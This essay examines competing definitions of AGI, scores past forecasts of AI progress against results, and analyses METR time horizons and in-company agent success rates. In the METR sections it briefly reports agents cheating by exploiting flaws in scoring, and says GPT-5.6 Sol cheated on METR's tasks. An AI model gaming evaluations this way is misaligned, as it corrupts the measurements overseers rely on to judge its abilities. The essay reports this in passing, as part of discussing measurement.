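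1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It needn't be perfect or know every subject, since no person is or does.
2. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without checking inside anyone's head, and should treat machines the same way.
3. Language models behave like intelligent people. They converse well enough to pass as human, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
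4. The things they lack, such as a body and goals of their own, aren't necessary for intelligence.
5. So current language models are generally intelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute every step.

They accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing what AGI means. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say it used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They have a point about the history, but a change in the word's meaning doesn't show what the machines can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out a related slip, which is to move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were obviously the same.

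**Judging by behaviour.** Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, without grasping anything abstract. When language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. He concludes that knowing a human brain produced an answer is itself evidence, and that using it isn't prejudice. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues similarly that next-word prediction, a known mechanism, already explains what the models do.

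The look-up table shows that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, but it's a much weaker reason to think Astra has none, because nobody could have stored the answers to private games that its developers never saw. It's also awkward to cite Legg and Hutter for the true meaning of AGI while rejecting behaviour as the test, since their definition depends only on what an agent achieves.

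The dispute over performance is about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that benchmarks are easy to game and that models remain brittle, struggle with long tasks and need people to set up and correct their work. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this adds little to their case because it is a forecast of impact rather than a measure of capability.

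They also play down AI's early mathematical results, arguing that some of the problems had stayed open because few people cared about them. This was reasonable when they wrote it, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding and well-known problem about networks. Their criticism that AI is brittle has held up better. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning across long documents.

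Chen and his three co-authors compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, who could count as intelligent despite answering only when asked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that self-directed behaviour was always part of the idea of AGI. Daniel Story, another Daily Nous commenter, points out that Chen's group is inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do, then accusing critics of human-centred bias for mentioning tasks that need a body.

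### One model under ten definitions

GPT-6 Astra is the natural model to test, since it's the one Brockman named. The verdicts below use its record at launch.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: breadth, at any level | Yes | The word |
| Chen and co-authors: as general as an individual person | Yes | Mostly the word |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task people can do | Probably not | Both |
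| Hendrycks and colleagues: a score of 100% | Probably not | Mostly evidence |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | No | Evidence |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Evidence |
| Fridman: builds a billion-dollar company | Not shown | Evidence |
| The reported contract test: able to earn $100 billion | Not shown | Evidence |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in many environments | No verdict possible | No pass mark |
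| LeCun: no such thing as general intelligence | Bad question | The word |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has the most generous definition. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He separates how broad an intelligence is from how good it is, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but too narrow to qualify. Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Because they define the term differently, the two men could agree about everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

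Chen's standard and Hassabis's sound almost identical, but one compares a machine with an individual and the other with the whole range of human ability. No individual can do most of what people can do. A good lawyer usually can't prove theorems or repair a database, so a machine that matches one educated person in every area is much less impressive than one that matches the best person at each task. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems that almost nobody could solve, and it compares very well with one person. It still has obvious gaps when compared with the whole range of human ability.

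One of those holes may be memory, which matters for the score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. Astra played far better when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, but keeping that reasoning for the length of a game isn't the same as learning a job over several years. Running the Hendrycks tests on Astra could settle most of this, though people would still disagree about whether a file of saved notes counts as memory.

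Of the definitions of AGI, Astra most clearly falls short of the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own figures. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows across several applications, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests system administration and software engineering. Artificial Analysis ranked it below its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These results don't compare Astra directly with human workers, which the Remote Labor Index, built from real freelance projects, comes closer to doing. But they are not what one would expect from a system that met the charter's definition. Much valuable work is also physical, such as fitting a boiler, and a language model can't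 do it.

It is hard to find a definition under which AGI arrived in September 2026. Models much weaker than Astra had met the loose definitions years or at least months earlier, and no model had met the strict ones. Brockman hedged his remark, and Astra was a large advance on ARC-AGI-3, but he had no good evidence for applying the term to Astra in particular. Huang's unqualified claim in March that "we've achieved AGI" was hype even by the definition he had just accepted.

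## Forecasts of AI capability compared with results

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to score because people disagree about what AGI is. Forecasts of narrower outcomes, such as a test score, a company's revenue or the solution of a famous problem by a given date, are much easier to check. Hundreds of people have made forecasts like these since 2022, and many have now come due. Most of those underestimated what AI would be able to do.

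### How to score a forecast

Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend as much on its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether it came true, as on the event itself. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, concerns a set of famous mathematical problems that carry prizes of $1 million each. To count, an AI has to solve one "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. An AI solved one in September 2026, but journals can take years to publish a proof, so the site could still score a forecast of 2026 as wrong. The median forecast of the 17 people who had answered by mid-2026 was December 2035.

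The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

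Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If they give 90% intervals for quantities, nine in ten of those intervals should contain the true figure. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, so he could tell that his readers were overconfident before any question came due.

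Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. A good record can also mislead. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked their answers about six years later and found them remarkably good, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. He then checked the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group the same questions. Nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. ChatGPT, released three months after that survey ended, met five that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. They had also predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that an AI had already reached in 2019.

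Alexander's explanation is that researchers partly answer with whatever number of years sounds reasonable, such as five for a medium-hard task, no matter when they are asked. The numbers they gave in 2016 happened to be about right.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by group. The general public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule, since he gave three to six months and it took eighteen at his own company.

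Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run it since June 2025, and Todd joined that August. The table gives forecasts for the end of 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

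| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Well below 23% on average | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

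The first two rows count most against the forecasters, since AI passed their forecasts a full year early. For the third row, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record stood at 1.5 hours, and expected it to roughly double by December. METR published the new figure three days before the survey closed.

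Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for four months of forecasting and argument. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Across this question and three on language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and AI experts 24.6%.

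All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the four mistakes were not independent. Over all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The forecasters expected far more progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

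One group of forecasters got the benchmarks roughly right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had come through a newsletter and posts on X. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%), too high on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%). But they greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year on an annualised basis, when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

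### FrontierMath in log-odds

eWeek's *FrontierMath Benchmark Exposes AI Struggles in Advanced Math* reported that when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems, all previously unpublished. On the benchmark's hardest tier, a version of GPT-5.2 set a record of 31% in January 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026).

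Percentage scores can't follow a straight line for long. A rise from 2% to 40% in a year, which would seem inexplicable to anyone who extends scores that way, adds 38 points. At that rate, the score would reach 78% after the second year and 116% after the third, which is impossible.

A better method uses odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The log-odds of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

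log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Adding the same step to the log-odds each year multiplies the odds by the same number each year. The score then climbs slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%, which is how benchmark scores often behave. For FrontierMath the sum goes like this:

1. At 2%, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204, and the log-odds are −3.89.
2. At 40%, the odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.667, and the log-odds are −0.41.
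3. The step from late 2024 to the end of 2025 is therefore 3.49, a 33-fold rise in the odds.
4. The same step again gives log-odds of 3.08, which is a score of about 96% at the end of 2026.

The method's forecast depends on the starting score. The forecast of about 96% was close to the real score, which was 94% by September. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% in December 2024. The log-odds of 24% are −1.15, so the step to 40% is only 0.75. Repeating that step gives a forecast of about 58% for the same year, 38 points lower.

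A careful forecaster at the end of 2025 had good reason to use the newer score of 24% as the baseline rather than 2%. Her forecast would have been far too low because progress sped up. Measured from o3's score, the odds roughly doubled in 2025, then rose about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Todd admits he made a similar mistake in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

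He also admitted that he had been wrong to think linearly about the low end of the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each slightly more than doubles the odds, but the smaller rise is easier to dismiss as trivial.

Progress on a benchmark doesn't always follow the expected S-curve. Some of Epoch's forecasters argued that SWE-bench Verified scores were on the steep part of the curve and would soon be close to the ceiling, but scores stopped at 81%.

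### A prize problem, 28 years early

The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey with 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

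Even people inside OpenAI had little warning. A few weeks earlier, the company had published ten other results. Its researcher Noam Brown said they had tried other major problems without success: "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 families of problems. The problems included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that solving the weaker form would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. The full Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, was solved in November, again with AI.

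According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI asked its model to try about 4,000 problems, so most attempts failed. But the successes took an average of three hours of computing each, mostly from a single prompt, and they covered 90 of one list's top 500 open problems.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* questioned the significance of AI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture in the spring. A mathematician got a model that was already public to reproduce the result, which suggests that OpenAI may have succeeded by searching widely rather than by building a much more intelligent model. This is a fair objection to treating each new theorem as a leap in intelligence, but it doesn't make the forecasts any more accurate, because the researchers were estimating when AI would solve such a problem by any method.

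Some forecasters were closer than the survey's median. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the most confident quarter of the expert panel in 2025 gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

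The survey's forecasts are inconsistent, which is a more serious problem than one wrong date. Its respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Yet their typical date for machines proving a famous theorem was twelve years later. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a median date of 2098. A similar gap appeared in 2016, when the two wordings produced 2061 and 2138. Most of these researchers have probably never worked out a view, and answers that move by half a century with the wording are weak evidence of when anything will happen. Only 10% of those invited replied, and the organisers think the sample has too few people from the leading companies, who might have been better informed.

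### Musk, AI 2027 and Marcus

Elon Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI were hype, and postponing the date didn't make them any better. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI vastly smarter than humans was less than five years away. In April 2024 he said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years. Both deadlines have passed. Models now beat nearly everyone at mathematics, but in April 2026 none could match the best people in every field, and nothing that existed in 2020 supported a five-year forecast.

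AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It describes, in dated instalments, how AI might come to automate its own development and then far surpass people, so its predictions can be checked one by one. The team later compared the scenario with events and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, progress that takes twelve months in the scenario would take sixteen in reality.

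This is impressive for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction. It even underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the AI Futures Project also lists clear misses. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies are less secure than the scenario assumed. The team's biggest error was about how much the public would care. The team has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, so on that measure reality is further behind the scenario.

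The scenario's most dramatic events are still in the future, so a good grade for 2025 and 2026 covers only the less dramatic half. If the 75% pace held, AI companies would reach the point in mid-2027 where they would rather lose their human programmers than their AI ones. Kokotajlo now expects AI to set off a runaway acceleration of its own development that year "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The evidence behind the recent alarm includes a METR report that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important data in the report, so outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is.

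Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He was right that AGI would not arrive that year, which Musk got wrong, but this was an easy prediction. Several others were hard to get wrong. Marcus himself judged that GPT-5 was "underwhelming", that the economics "look dubious" and that agents weren't reliable, and he counted all three predictions as correct.

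Marcus's predictions for 2026 have the same weakness. He forecast that 2025 would prove to be the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fall, so a rise in 2026 could not prove him wrong. He also wrote that many would agree AI had reached diminishing returns from scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power). FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the following nine months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AI's advance in mathematics. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", but it came true within about fifteen months. To his credit, Marcus had warned that his 2026 predictions would probably do worse than the previous year's.

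### Objections to the scoring

Todd's scorecard may be biased, since he had argued publicly for short timelines, he chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of his own were never formal. Still, he reports his misses, and the panel recorded its forecasts before anyone knew the results. His ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall finding. Superforecasters may have been slowest over the whole period, but by the spring of 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

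A more serious objection is that forecasters ask about what they can measure. A benchmark needs problems with answers that are easy to check, and AI companies train models most effectively on those same problems. Mathematics is the extreme case. An answer is right or wrong, so a model can learn from millions of attempts, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. Nobody can mark a negotiation or a hiring decision that way. If forecasters had predicted progress on such work in 2025, they might have been too optimistic, and no benchmark score would have shown the error.

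Revenue is the best answer to this objection, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores, and forecasters underestimated revenue too. But revenue shows only that people are buying. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but that AI has not yet transformed the world as others predicted.

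### Why the panel still says 2050

Despite so many surprises, experts have not moved their dates for AGI close to the present. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, with experts giving a 25% chance by 2039.

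The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to 40% and moves the date for even odds to the later 2050s. The survey also predates the autumn's mathematical results, but a few theorems probably wouldn't have changed the forecast much, because the definition requires *every* such occupation and the date therefore depends on the slowest one.

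Short-run accuracy has also been a poor guide to whose long-run view to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that came due had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Among Epoch's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The two groups disagree mainly about what a high test score implies. One person thinks an AI that does very well on the tests will soon automate AI research and speed up everything else, while another thinks the tests leave out most of what makes research hard. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about hypothetical milestones like these because people who agreed on the measurements still disagreed about the consequences.

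In autumn 2026, AI researchers still disagreed about how close AGI was. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted in the first nine days of October as OpenAI's results came out. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and another record on an existing benchmark is unlikely to change their minds.

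## Software agents: from test scores to unsupervised work

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is over what a high test score implies for real work. Software agents allow a direct comparison because they now have both test scores and records of how often they succeed inside the companies that build them.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quoted his "may" correctly, then reported that agents *will* join the workforce. Altman gave a deadline but no probability, and he didn't say what would count as joining. On a loose reading, agents did join in 2025, since programmers were using them at work. Materially changing companies' output is a much higher bar, and even OpenAI doesn't seem to have met it that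 year. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its median researcher was still making only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and agents' total running time across the research organisation was below total human working time until June 2026. Insurers and hospitals are unlikely to have changed more than the company that makes the agents. Altman was right about the direction, but his claim about companies' output was at least half a year early.

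### What "autonomous" can mean

Suppose a company gives an agent a bug report. People might call the agent autonomous for any of these reasons:

- **No instruction at each step.** The agent decides which files to open and what to change.
- **No review of the result.** The fix goes out to customers without anybody reading it.
- **No person responsible.** If the fix deletes customers' records, nobody at the company has to answer for it.

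Agents now routinely work without step-by-step instructions. The claim that their work can go unreviewed is much stronger, because it requires the agent to be right nearly every time, or its mistakes to have minor consequences. Making nobody responsible for the work is a legal and management decision that can't be settled with test scores. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system.

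Benchmarks mostly test whether agents can work without step-by-step instructions. They also make review look easier than it is, because a program grades the answers and most workplaces have no such program.

### Timing people, then machines

The best-known measure of agents is METR's time horizon, which comes in a 50% and an 80% version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

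1. It assembles self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
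3. It runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of task length, which comes to this:

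*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent can work. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The figure applies only to the kinds of tasks tested, and horizons in other kinds of work may differ by orders of magnitude. METR's human testers also start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code might need far less than two hours for the same task.

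METR has published most of these warnings itself. Still, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized people in 2025 for treating the chart as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, arguing that it was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

### The record, and the shortage of long tasks

Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last two come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

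| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No robust figure |

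This is extraordinary progress, even allowing for the uncertainty in the later rows. The bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview is more than ten times o1's horizon. But we can't tell from the later rows whether progress has sped up, because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved one estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

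Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers have a month free to try one. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it already acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models (METR, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

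### From half the time to nearly always

An agent that fails half the time can't do important work without review, so how much shorter do tasks have to be before it becomes dependable?

The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* hours:

*p*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*, and setting it to 0.99 gives about 0.015*h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

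Real agents do worse than that on short tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. That would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours, but METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes.

So the risk of failure isn't the same for every minute of work. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 suggests that some tasks contain something the model can't do, and that length is only a rough guide to which ones. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

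This makes the real success curve flatter than one with a constant failure rate. On a 16-hour task, a constant failure rate would give Opus 4.5 a 10% chance of success, while a logistic curve through its two published horizons gives 33%. The logistic curve also puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. But it shows that a manager can learn little from a 50% horizon of nearly five hours about whether to stop checking the work.

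A flat curve is less of a problem if people can learn which tasks the agent always gets right, because they can then leave those tasks to it and do the rest themselves. The company figures show something like this happening.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration*, on how often agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them. The update uses the method described in OpenAI's first report, in which an AI classifier judges whether each job succeeded and estimates how long it would have taken a person. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

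| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), their success rate was 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. This pattern fits the idea that agents fail at particular kinds of task rather than at random.

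The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures show that the famous charts are badly misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons people infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

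Naam's 16-minute estimate of the 80% horizon includes an upward adjustment, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible jobs and the agents' tools sometimes break. The two success rates that OpenAI highlighted give 16 minutes without any adjustment. If 10% of the jobs were impossible and OpenAI left them out, the estimate would rise to about 26 minutes, and if 20% were impossible, to about 44 minutes. Naam is right that the 80% horizon is well under an hour, but the exact number is uncertain because it lies far below the range of the two groups. The Google figure deserves less confidence because it comes from a chart covering only one period.

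But the gap depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50%, OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of a little over two hours, about a seventh of Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Naam reports that METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold just because its testers don't know the code and a company's staff do. The gap is wider for newer models. Todd puts the strongest public ones at 30–40 hours, apparently at 50% success, which is 14 to 18 times the OpenAI figure, more than METR expected but much less than 33 times.

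Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast, but whether the data support him also depends on the success rate used. At 80%, the implied horizon barely changed in seven months, while at 50% it doubled about every five months, close to the pace METR found on its benchmark. On these figures, OpenAI's agents got much better at long jobs they used to fail but did not become much more reliable on short ones.

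Naam's comparison may also be too harsh on the agents. If the classifier often misjudges how long a job would take, some hard jobs end up among the short ones, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which could keep the success rate flat even as ability rises. But the bias could also favor the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the improvement.

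Even with these corrections, the agents would still be working under supervision. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

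In September, OpenAI claimed it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that succeeds a third of the time could qualify. The claim is defensible, but it would be hype if it left out the words "under human direction".

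### Why people delegate work that often fails

OpenAI's researchers value these agents despite their unreliability. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and the top tenth by usage each used about $23,000 or more. Each day, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, eleven times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay the list price, so their usage doesn't show that the agents are worth that price. Still, they probably wouldn't use the agents this much if the agents wasted their time.

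An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a job takes a professional 10 hours and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, she spends one hour checking and has a 54% chance of then doing the job herself. That averages 6.4 hours, which saves her more than a third of her time. The agent saves time on average once its success rate passes 10%, the checking time divided by the time the job takes. But she still has to check every attempt, and if checking takes five hours instead of one, she spends an average of 10.4 hours, more than if she had done the job without the agent.

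*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, which is closer to ordinary commercial work. It measures how often the agent's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The projects aren't limited to neat software tasks that a program can mark, so the index avoids two of the main complaints about METR's suite.

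The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%.

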